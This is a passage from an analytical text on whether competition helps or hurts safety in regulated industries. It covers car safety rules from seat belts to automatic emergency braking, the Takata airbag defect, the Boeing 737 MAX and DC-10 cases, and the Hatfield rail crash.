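The sales figures do not support that conclusion. Ford's sales fell by 25.5 per cent in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6 per cent, and Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6 to 28.4 per cent. Chevrolet had also restyled its cars that year, while Ford had barely changed its own. Some Ford officials claimed that the campaign had sold 200,000 more cars than expected, or about 12 per cent of the year's sales, but nobody can check what sales would have been without it.

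Orders for optional equipment are better evidence of what buyers wanted. Ford said that 45 per cent of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, though another count puts belts at 11 per cent. By comparison, only 4 per cent had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford also ran short of belts because it suddenly wanted 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month. There was a market for safety, though most buyers did without belts.

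Competition briefly raised standards. GM had said it would not offer belts, but changed its mind within weeks of Ford's launch. Ronan repeats Ralph Nader's claim that GM executives then pressed Ford to end the campaign because talk of crashes would discourage people from buying cars. If Nader is right, too little competition hurt the campaign, since the largest firm persuaded a rival to stop competing on safety.

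Buyers could not easily tell good seat belts from bad ones. In 1956 Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, tried 39 brands and found two-thirds failed minimum standards. The failures included belts offered as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. The car makers' trade association had opposed an early attempt to write a common belt standard, arguing that the industry's engineers were already working on one.

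### The 1966 Act and the passive-restraint rule

In 1965 Ralph Nader, a lawyer, accused the industry of neglecting safety in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. GM hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act with no votes against. The Act directs the Secretary of Transportation to issue standards that are practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Veh. Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Ins* (1983). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now issues these standards. Makers certify their own cars, but they cannot legally sell one that fails a standard.

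The first standards required cars to have seat belts, but few people wore them. In 1969 the department therefore proposed passive restraints, such as airbags and belts that fasten themselves, which protect people without their having to do anything.

In a taped Oval Office meeting on 27 April 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, Ford's chairman and president, complained to President Nixon that safety rules were raising prices while Japanese makers gained ground. Within months the Department of Transportation was planning to postpone passive restraints from 1973 to 1975. The timing suggests that the lobbying worked, although a federal court also delayed the rule in 1972 because the government had not specified its test dummies precisely enough. In the meantime, makers could fit an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front had buckled up. Drivers hated the interlock,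 and in 1974 Congress forbade NHTSA to require it.

GM offered airbags on some of its large cars from 1974 to 1976, for roughly $200 to $300. It had prepared to make 100,000 a year but sold about 10,000 in three years. Critics said that GM had hardly advertised them and that dealers talked customers out of buying them. Most buyers who knew little about airbags were unwilling to pay a few hundred dollars for them, but, as with Ford in 1956, we can't tell from the sales how much buyers would have wanted the product if the company had promoted it.

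In 1977 the government again ordered passive restraints, this time in stages starting with the 1982 models. It expected car makers to put airbags in 60 per cent of cars. By 1981 they were planning to fit automatic belts in about 99 per cent, mostly a cheaper kind that the owner could detach and leave detached. The Reagan administration then repealed the rule, arguing that so many people would detach the belts that the benefits no longer justified the cost.

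State Farm, an insurer, challenged the repeal, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the government. Justice White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags before it abandoned the whole rule, though four would have accepted its reasoning about detachable belts.

Most car makers fought the airbag rule together, even though it would have stopped rivals from selling cheaper cars without airbags. Fear of rivals therefore cannot fully explain their resistance. They may have expected higher prices to reduce sales for everyone. They also doubted the technology, and some of their doubts proved correct. The federal test required airbags to protect an unbelted adult man, which took a powerful inflator. NHTSA later attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008, many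 of them children's, to airbags inflating in low-speed crashes. From 1997 it let makers use less powerful airbags.

In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, ordered passive restraints in 10 per cent of 1987 models, rising to all 1990 models. She would cancel the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws by April 1989. Car makers funded a large campaign for such laws. Many states passed them, but too few of the laws met her conditions, so the order stayed in force. A 1991 statute required airbags for both front seats in all new cars by the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later.

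### How safety became a selling point

Chrysler acted before that statute, making driver airbags standard in all its American-built cars by the 1990 model year and advertising them heavily. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had complained about safety rules to Nixon in 1971. But once the law required some form of passive restraint, choosing an airbag added less cost, and Chrysler could offer buyers a feature that many rivals did not yet have.

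Volvo and Mercedes-Benz had already shown that some people would pay for a safer car. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and let other makers use the patent. Mercedes began selling cars with airbags in 1980, long after GM had given up on them. Both firms sold expensive cars, so the price of an airbag made less difference to their customers. Belt use in the United States rose from about 14 per cent in the early 1980s to 49 per cent in 1990, mainly because of new state belt laws. People who buckle up every day may find it easier to think about crashes when choosing a car.

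Published crash tests let all buyers compare the safety of cars. In 1979, NHTSA began crashing new cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour and publishing the results, and it introduced star ratings for the 1994 models. IIHS, the insurers' institute, added its own tests in 1995. Car makers don't pay NHTSA or IIHS to test their cars, and insurers save money when fewer people get hurt.

European makers at first resisted similar ratings. When the Euro NCAP programme published its first results in February 1997, makers complained that no car could ever earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 did so five months later.

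Mannering and Winston (1995) found that demand for airbags grew as people learned about them, and argued that car makers had responded to demand reasonably well. The need for buyers to learn about airbags helps explain GM's failure in the 1970s, when almost nobody knew someone an airbag had saved. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2015) used the timing of the airbag rules to compare prices of otherwise similar cars. Their results imply that the median buyer valued preventing one death at $9 million to $11 million, although buyers varied widely. Those amounts are close to the values US regulators use, so buyers as a group were not ignoring safety by the 1990s.

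Makers also redesigned cars to do well in the tests. In IIHS's 1995 test, a car hits a barrier with part of its front end. Farmer (2005), an IIHS researcher, found that drivers of cars with the best rating were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the worst. Safer drivers might choose better-rated cars, which would exaggerate the difference, but the result suggests that the rating reflects how well a car protects its driver.

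In 2012 IIHS introduced a harder crash test, in which only the driver's front corner hits the barrier. Makers strengthened their cars, and many soon earned the top rating. IIHS then tested the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had done well on the driver's side, and only one would have earned the top rating. Some makers had evidently strengthened only the side they expected IIHS to test. After IIHS began rating the passenger's side too, makers improved it.

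Ratings also leave some vehicles without the safety features they cover. When NHTSA's ratings included electronic stability control and rear visibility but the law did not yet require them, only about 70 per cent of vehicles had them. Makers can lobby over what a rating measures. The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reports that in 2025 NHTSA postponed tougher tests after the makers' trade group complained that very few vehicles would qualify for the top ratings. The group also made a better argument, that NHTSA had not published its procedure for testing pedestrian protection.

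### Do drivers cancel out the benefit?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the early federal standards had saved no lives overall. He reasoned that drivers who feel better protected may drive faster or pay less attention. He estimated how factors such as income, speed and alcohol had affected road deaths before the standards, and used this to predict deaths from 1966 to 1972. Actual deaths were about as high as predicted, although engineers had expected the standards to reduce them by about a sixth. His data over time suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying and more crashes were causing injury or damage.

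Critics objected that Peltzman's totals mixed regulated cars with trucks and motorcycles that the rules hardly covered. His prediction also assumed that the old relationships would hold while the number of young drivers was growing fast. Crandall and Graham (1984) found some sign that drivers took more risks, but the lives saved inside cars outweighed the harm from this. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied belt laws that American states introduced at different times, which gave them a much better comparison group. The laws reduced deaths among people in cars and had no clear effect on deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

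Some later research supports Peltzman. Peterson, Hoffer and Millner (1995) found that Virginia drivers whose cars had airbags seemed to drive more aggressively. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had not significantly reduced their accidents or injuries. But few drivers in such a sample have serious crashes, so a useful reduction in deaths would be hard to detect. Drivers probably offset some of the benefit by driving less carefully, but the studies of belt laws make it unlikely that they offset all of it.

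### Takata's inflators

After 1991, car makers had to buy millions of airbags a year from a few suppliers, and they bargained hard over the price. Takata, a Japanese supplier, switched around 2000 to a propellant based on ammonium nitrate, which was cheaper than the alternatives. Years of heat and humidity can break down this propellant so that it burns too fast, bursts the metal inflator and throws fragments at the driver or passenger.

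In 2016 *The New York Times* reported that in the late 1990s GM had told Autoliv, a competitor of Takata, that Takata's inflators were up to 30 per cent cheaper and that Autoliv risked losing GM's business if it could not match them. Autoliv's chemists examined Takata's design, judged the propellant too dangerous and refused to use it. The account comes largely from former Autoliv staff, who had reason to make their old employer look good. Even so, it describes suppliers competing on price when differences in quality were hard to see, and one supplier that kept its standards and lost orders.

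Car buyers could not tell which propellant their airbags contained, just as patients cannot tell how well a factory made their pills. The car makers were expert customers, but they relied on test results that Takata later admitted falsifying. Crash ratings did not reveal the defect, because NHTSA and IIHS test new cars and the propellant took years to decay. The defect led to the recall of about 67 million airbags in the United States, where NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud and filed for bankruptcy in 2017, so it could pay for only part of the damage.

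### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect a likely collision, and brakes if the driver does not. In March 2016, 20 car makers with more than 99 percent of the US market promised to make it standard on nearly all light vehicles by September 2022, and on heavier pickups and vans three years later (IIHS, 2016). IIHS and NHTSA negotiated the agreement and published each maker's progress every year. NHTSA estimated that the agreement would make the technology standard three years sooner than a rule would.

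The table gives the percentage of each maker's light vehicles that had the system. The 2017 figures come from PropertyCasualty360's *Automakers make progress on AEB commitment* (2018) and the later ones from IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). The makers reported the figures themselves and could leave out cars with manual gearboxes.

| Maker | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 |
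|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| Toyota | 56 | over 95 | over 95 |
| Honda | 30 | 93 | 100 |
| General Motors | 20 | 73 | 98 |
| Stellantis (formerly Fiat Chrysler) | 6 | 96 | 96 |
| Ford | 2 | 98 | 98 |
| Porsche | 0 | 70 | 96 |

All 20 makers met the target for light vehicles by August 2023, the end of the first production year it covered. Some would have fitted the system anyway, as Mercedes already had, but the deadline probably hurried the slower ones. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reports that Stellantis went from 43 per cent to over 95 per cent in a single year. GM and Porsche made up most of their shortfall in the final year. Since almost every maker had signed, none had to worry much that rivals would save money by leaving the system out. Anyone could also check the promise against a number and a date,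 unlike some voluntary commitments by AI companies.

The promise was easier to keep because it required little. A braking system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 in both. Most deaths and injuries happen at higher speeds, and the systems did not have to detect pedestrians. The later target covers all the makers' vehicles together, so they could meet it while leaving the braking system off many of the heaviest. In 2023 only 6 per cent of GM's vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds had it.

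In 2021 Congress ordered a binding standard. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires cars, from September 2029, to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA expected this to save at least 362 lives a year. It doubted that ratings would spread pedestrian detection as fast as they had spread other equipment, because the system protects people outside the car. Buyers may well pay less for equipment that protects others.

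The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the car makers' trade group, sued over the rule in January 2025. Its press release, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025), says that only one vehicle in NHTSA's tests met the stopping requirements. The group wanted the European standard, which accepts a system that makes a crash less severe without preventing it. NHTSA had already responded to such complaints by saying that many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided collisions at speeds above those in its existing tests. Both claims can be true, since a car may pass several of the tests and still fail the full standard.

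The court suspended the case in February 2025, at the government's request, while the new administration reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. According to Land Line, the agency said that the technology had advanced more slowly than expected and that, without the delay, makers might have cars they could not legally sell. The lawsuit was still pending, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change.

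If the automatic emergency braking rule would save 362 lives a year, building cars to the old standard for two more years would eventually lead to about 700 more deaths, or fewer if car makers improve their systems anyway. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary. NHTSA justified the proposed delay with tests of 2025 models, which performed poorly at high speed and in low light. About three-quarters of pedestrians killed on American roads are hit in the dark.

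## Aircraft design under pressure from a rival

Boeing and Airbus build nearly all of the world's large airliners. In 2011 Boeing launched the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. Two new MAX jets crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The Democratic majority's staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republicans called it partisan. The internal emails quoted in the report are therefore stronger evidence than its conclusions about motive.

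### An order from American Airlines

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to burn up to 15 per cent less fuel. A month later the head of Boeing's airliner division told staff that he saw little business case for putting new engines on the 737. He expected Boeing to build a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade instead.

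American Airlines had bought only Boeing jets for more than ten years. That spring its head told Boeing's chief executive that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, including 130 neos. It also promised to buy 100 current 737s and 100 re-engined 737s, a model Boeing had not yet launched. By the end of August Boeing had launched the re-engined model, with commitments from five customers for 496 aircraft.

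An analyst estimated at the time that developing a new aircraft would cost Boeing about $10 billion, and putting new engines on the 737 about $3 billion. Boeing's latest all-new design, the 787, had also been years late. But the 737 dated from the 1960s and sat low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new, larger engines further forward and higher. In some conditions this pushed the nose up, so Boeing added software to counter it.

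### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

When an airline buys a new version of an aircraft, the FAA decides how much extra training its pilots need. Simulator sessions cost money and keep pilots from flying. If a computer course was enough, airlines that already flew 737s could switch to the MAX cheaply, which gave them a reason not to buy from Airbus. The MAX programme's chief engineer told committee staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

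In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million. The rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. About 7 to 8 per cent of the profit on Southwest's aircraft therefore depended on the FAA's decision.

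The training goal also affected the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one, as on the 787. Managers rejected it because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Some foreign airlines later asked for simulator sessions, and Boeing's chief technical pilot talked at least one of them out of it.

### One sensor and a larger role

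The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal surface on the tail to push the nose down when it rose too steeply into the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for measuring this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

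Boeing relied on pilots to recognise the fault and stop it. Federal guidance assumes they will react within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react and called the result "catastrophic". At least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 mentioned this test. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or the airlines, and Boeing replied that the rules did not require it to share the documents.

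In June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might require more certification work and training. In 2015 an employee asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS, but Boeing did not change the design.

Boeing originally intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the tail surface 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the more powerful version. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the change. The chief engineer later said he had approved the change without knowing that MCAS used one sensor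 or could activate repeatedly.

In January 2017 a Boeing employee asked the FAA group that set training standards to delete MCAS from its report, according to the charge the Justice Department filed four years later. US airlines had to base their training on this report. The FAA certified the MAX that March and estimated that pilots of the previous 737 could complete the computer course in about two hours.

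### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air took off with a faulty replacement sensor, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the tail surface, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log. The next day another crew flew the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

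An alert that the two sensors disagreed could have pointed to the fault. It was a standard feature of the MAX, but a software mistake had disabled it on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017, planned to correct it in 2020 and told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the crash.

Six weeks after the crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its life, killing over 2,900 people, if MCAS was not corrected. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March.

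Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, the missing information in the manuals, the badly repaired sensor and the crew's handling of the emergency. American and French investigators accepted that MCAS contributed to the Ethiopian crash, but complained that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the pilots. Better-prepared crews might have saved both aircraft, as the crew on 28 October saved theirs, but Boeing's efforts to limit training and keep MCAS out of the manuals made this less likely.

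### Inspectors on the maker's payroll

The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to check on its behalf whether a design meets FAA rules. As with classification societies in shipping, the company they check pays them. These representatives depend more on that company than a society does on any one shipowner, because it is their only employer, while a society that loses one shipowner can keep others.

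In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. That year, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activations and faulty sensor data. His colleagues discounted them, and he did not tell the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test and did not tell the FAA either. The committee acknowledged that not all such omissions broke FAA rules.

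Delegation is defensible because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than outsiders do, and flying became much safer while the FAA relied on them. But the FAA has to know which systems to examine itself. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, and the FAA did not analyse it in detail until after the Lion Air crash. Even then, a draft FAA review in February 2019 concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations.

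The rules were also less strict for an old design. New types of airliner had long carried a system that ranks warnings so that pilots know which to deal with first. The FAA excused the MAX because adding one to a 737 would be expensive and impractical. Such a system might have reduced the crews' confusion in both crashes, and the 737 is Boeing's only airliner family without one. The exception made updating the 737 even cheaper relative to building a new aircraft.

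### How much does competition explain?

Competition explains well why Boeing hurried and why it wanted to avoid simulator training for pilots. Boeing changed its plans within months of learning about American's order, and its contract with Southwest meant that requiring simulator training would cost Boeing money.

Competitive pressure is a weaker explanation for MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. The MAX already had two, and an earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker compared two sensors, so using the second would have cost little. A comparison might have required a new warning and more training, but nobody has established that Boeing rejected it for that reason. The engineers may instead have misjudged how quickly pilots would react.

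Boeing's critics put more blame on its management. They say its priorities changed after it merged with another aircraft maker, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant Boeing to be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". The economist William Lazonick calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends from 2013 to 2019. That is about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft.

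Boeing was not in financial distress, unlike the small airlines that had more accidents after bad years. It could easily have afforded more testing. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours of electronics testing on the MAX and considered cutting 11,000 hours of flight-test support and simulator work. Even at $1,000 an hour, all 13,000 hours would have cost $13 million, about as much as Boeing later earned on a single MAX.

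Still, the same management had been planning a new aircraft until American Airlines called. Management culture may explain how Boeing responded to Airbus better than it explains why Boeing had to respond. Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably have designed a new airliner that did not need MCAS. A regulator that examined MCAS properly would probably have made Boeing correct the software before anyone died.

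### What two competitors imply

One rival was enough to make Boeing rush the MAX. When there are only two sellers, an order that one loses goes to the other, and a single airline may order hundreds of aircraft. The case is evidence against a simple version of the view that safety improves when fewer firms compete.

Having few firms in a market also makes it harder for customers to punish a bad one. Airlines that distrusted the MAX could not easily switch, because Airbus had already sold several years of production. Boeing had the healthy profit margin that, in Kranton's model, gives a firm a reason to protect its reputation. It still compromised on safety, perhaps because even expert buyers could not see a system that Boeing had left out of the manuals. We can't tell from one case whether a third maker would have increased the pressure or given airlines a useful alternative.

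### The DC-10's cargo door

An earlier race helped reduce the number of makers to two. In the late 1960s, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed designed very similar three-engined jets, the DC-10 and the TriStar, for a market that could probably support only one. The DC-10 entered service in August 1971, about eight months before the TriStar.

The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, so the air pressure inside pushed it against its latches. Ground staff could close the door without the latches fully engaging. If the door burst open in flight, the hold lost pressure and the cabin floor above could collapse onto the control cables. This happened to an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, in June 1972. The pilots kept just enough control to land, and everyone survived.

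The NTSB recommended a safer lock and vents to protect the floor. FAA staff prepared a binding order, but the head of the FAA instead reached an informal agreement with the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division. Under the agreement, the company would ask airlines to modify the door, and the FAA would not compel them. A binding order would also have brought bad publicity while airlines were choosing between the DC-10 and the TriStar.

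Two weeks after the Windsor accident, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair, warned his managers that more cargo doors would come open and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair did not pass on his warning, partly because it feared having to pay for the changes. On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people. Factory records listed the door as modified, but workers had not finished the job. The FAA then made the door changes compulsory.

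Lockheed faced the same competitive pressure, and its TriStar had no comparable door accidents, so competition did not make a dangerous door inevitable. Lockheed lost heavily on the TriStar and stopped building airliners. Its engine supplier, Rolls-Royce, went bankrupt and delayed the aircraft, which probably hurt Lockheed more than any extra care over safety did.

### What a crash costs the maker

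In May 1979 a DC-10 lost an engine on take-off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. McDonnell Douglas's shares fell by about 10 per cent in four days, a loss of roughly $100 million, and by another 10 per cent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. The shares recovered some of this loss once investigators suspected faulty maintenance. Estimates of the net effect in the studies that Rose reviewed range from a loss of 22 per cent to a gain of 1 per cent, depending on the dates used.

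The crash of a DC-10 at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989 had almost no effect on McDonnell Douglas's share price, although early reports blamed the design of the hydraulic system. The shares fell 0.9 per cent the next day, while the market fell 0.7 per cent. Chalk (1987) studied 19 earlier accidents in which a fault in the aircraft played a part and found that the manufacturer's shares fell by an average of about 4 per cent over five days. He found no significant effect for Boeing or Lockheed, and the 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago probably accounts for much of the average.

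Passengers reacted little to two DC-10 crashes. On 18 routes, the DC-10's share of traffic did not change systematically from the six months before the 1979 crash to the six months after. After the 1989 crash, passengers avoided the DC-10 only briefly.

Chalk concluded that the market can force makers to invest in safety even if passengers know nothing about engineering. Rose doubts this because investors reacted strongly only after the FAA had grounded the fleet, when it might have ordered expensive changes before McDonnell Douglas could sell more DC-10s. Investors may have feared the regulator more than any loss of trust. Airline share prices fit her explanation. American's shares fell by a statistically insignificant 2 per cent after the crash and by 5.3 per cent after the grounding. Shares in other airlines that flew the DC-10 fell by 2.9 per cent after the grounding, while those of airlines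 without DC-10s were unaffected.

Boeing's share price followed a similar pattern. It was $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash and $440 nine days before the Ethiopian one, so the first crash did not lower it for long. By December 2019, with the MAX grounded, it was $355. These prices are not adjusted for the rest of the market. The second crash came only days before the grounding, so we can't separate the effect of the crash from that of the grounding.

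By January 2020, Boeing estimated that the crashes would cost it nearly $19 billion, almost twice the projected cost of developing a new aircraft. Most of this came from the grounding, which lasted 20 months in the United States. The penalty was severe, but it came eight years after Boeing decided to update the 737, and the chief executive who made that decision had already retired.

### Boeing after the grounding

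Boeing made MCAS less powerful and connected it to both sensors (Fortune, 2024). It also recommended the simulator training it had spent years trying to avoid. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems critical to safety. The FAA can still let manufacturers' employees act on its behalf, but it must now approve each of them and can fine supervisors who interfere with them.

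On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, but nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and refitted it without its four bolts. It blamed inadequate training and supervision at Boeing, and criticised the FAA's oversight. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, had warned in 2018 that schedule pressure was harming quality. He testified that he told a manager the armed forces would have stopped production, and the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

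Unlike in 2011, Boeing was under pressure to deliver aircraft it had already sold. It had thousands of orders but would collect most of the money only on delivery. After the accident the FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month, so Boeing could no longer gain by rushing to build more. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. It had also taken over the final safety certification of each new MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing do some of this work again, in alternate weeks.

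The criminal case had less effect. In January 2021 the government charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company paid $2.5 billion and kept to certain conditions. According to Inside Defense, $1.8 billion was compensation for airlines and $500 million for victims' relatives, so about a tenth was a criminal penalty. According to the agreement, two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors tried only one employee, the former chief technical pilot. An update to the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* records that a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

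The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* describes what happened next. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. In return, Boeing would pay and invest more than $1.1 billion, including another $445 million for the families, according to the Associated Press's *Justice Department Reaches Deal to Allow Boeing to Avoid Prosecution* (2025). The judge dismissed the charge that November. Some of the families appealed and lost, and the appeals court's ruling took effect on 18 June 2026, more than seven years after the second crash.

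## British rail privatization and the Hatfield crash

Unlike Boeing, which had one rival, Railtrack had no competitors after it took over Britain's main railway tracks in 1994. Yet trains kept running at full speed over a rail near Hatfield that inspectors had found to be in poor condition. The rail broke on 17 October 2000, killing four people. Critics blamed the way the government had broken up and sold the railway.

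### Where the companies competed

State-owned British Rail had run both the trains and the track. The Railways Act 1993 allowed the government to separate them. By 1997 it had split British Rail into more than 100 companies and transferred its activities to private owners, according to Pollitt and Smith (2001). Railtrack received the track, signals and most stations. Train operators leased their trains from other companies and bid for franchises to run passenger services for a fixed number of years. Railtrack paid contractors, including Balfour Beatty, to inspect and maintain the track.

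Companies therefore competed for franchises and contracts, but rarely ran rival trains on the same line. Passengers who distrusted the track could travel by road, but train operators had no other track to use. Of the four changes that people confuse, this was mainly privatization and outsourcing. As with ValuJet's aircraft maintenance, safety came to depend on one company checking another's work.

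The railway also became busier. Pollitt and Smith report that passenger miles grew by 21 per cent and freight traffic by 19 per cent between 1992/93 and 1999/2000. More traffic wears out rails faster and leaves less time to repair them.

### A rail that was due for replacement

The train was travelling from London to Leeds at about 115 miles per hour. Most of its coaches left the track, and the buffet car hit the structures that held up the overhead wires. All four people who died were in the buffet car, and more than 70 others were injured. Investigators reassembled the broken rail from over 300 pieces, BreakingNews.ie reported.

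The rail had suffered from rolling contact fatigue. A train's weight rests on a small patch of steel under each wheel, and repeated loading starts cracks at or near the surface of the rail head. Some cracks turn downwards and grow until the rail breaks. Grinding a thin layer off the surface can remove the cracks while they are shallow. Ingenia's *Why Rails Crack* explains that engineers fully understood the causes only through research after the crash, but they already knew about the danger. British Rail had studied this type of fatigue in the 1970s, and a letter of December 1999 warned that Railtrack's track specification did not guard against it well enough.

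Railtrack also knew about the cracks at Hatfield. Bradley's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* reports that the defects had been spotted 11 months before the crash. The industry's inquiry found that Railtrack had known about cracks for two years, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report*. The World Socialist Web Site (2001), citing a leaked draft of that inquiry, reported a proposal to replace the rail within six months. New rails were made available but never reached the right place for installation. Inspectors looked at the old rail again in the week before the crash. Railtrack tested rails with ultrasound, but the technique had apparently not been developed to find this kind of crack.

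In its interim findings, published in the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002), the official investigation board concluded that the rail should have been replaced or trains slowed down. It called for a new grinding strategy drawing on German and French practice, enough track access for maintenance, and a way to ensure that urgent replacements happened on time.

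### Who was responsible?

The official inquiry's final report, published in 2006, blamed Balfour Beatty for failing to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and Railtrack for failing to manage Balfour Beatty.

Railtrack was short of engineering knowledge because much of British Rail's had gone to the contractors. Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* quotes interviews from the final report. One Railtrack manager could not follow technical discussions of track work. Another, whose job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, said, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety".

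The board's recommendations suggest how the division of work made things worse. Railtrack needed systems to track basic facts, such as the number of defects in its own track. The companies needed to specify who was responsible for imposing speed restrictions. Railtrack also needed a way to send contractors urgent safety information without first completing a long procedure to amend the contract.

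Kemp, an engineer, thinks the inquiry paid too little attention to the government's design of the industry. Fatigue depends on both the wheel and the rail, which different companies now controlled. Commercial contracts made it harder for engineers to meet and agree on a compromise. He also argues that the cracked rails needed more maintenance than the government had expected or Railtrack had budgeted for with Balfour Beatty.

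He does not blame privatization alone. British Rail had never managed the contact between wheel and rail particularly well, and had not mentioned this type of fatigue in its requirements for new trains. The manufacturer of the trains used on this line had won the order from the state monopoly in a competitive bid, with two years to deliver and heavy penalties. This competitive pressure left its designers little reason to work on problems British Rail had not mentioned.

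### Penalties for late trains

Railtrack had to compensate train operators when faults in the track delayed their trains. The payments partly substituted for competition, since Railtrack had no rivals and might otherwise have had little reason to keep trains on time. But they also made caution expensive, because Railtrack lost money as soon as it imposed a speed restriction or closed a line to replace a rail, while a cracked rail cost it nothing until it broke.

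The board recommended removing any "perverse incentive" from maintenance contracts and ending any conflict between service targets and safety. It did not find that anyone at Hatfield had refused to slow the trains because doing so would have meant a payment. The penalties are a plausible reason for the delay, but there is better evidence for poor management and lost expertise.

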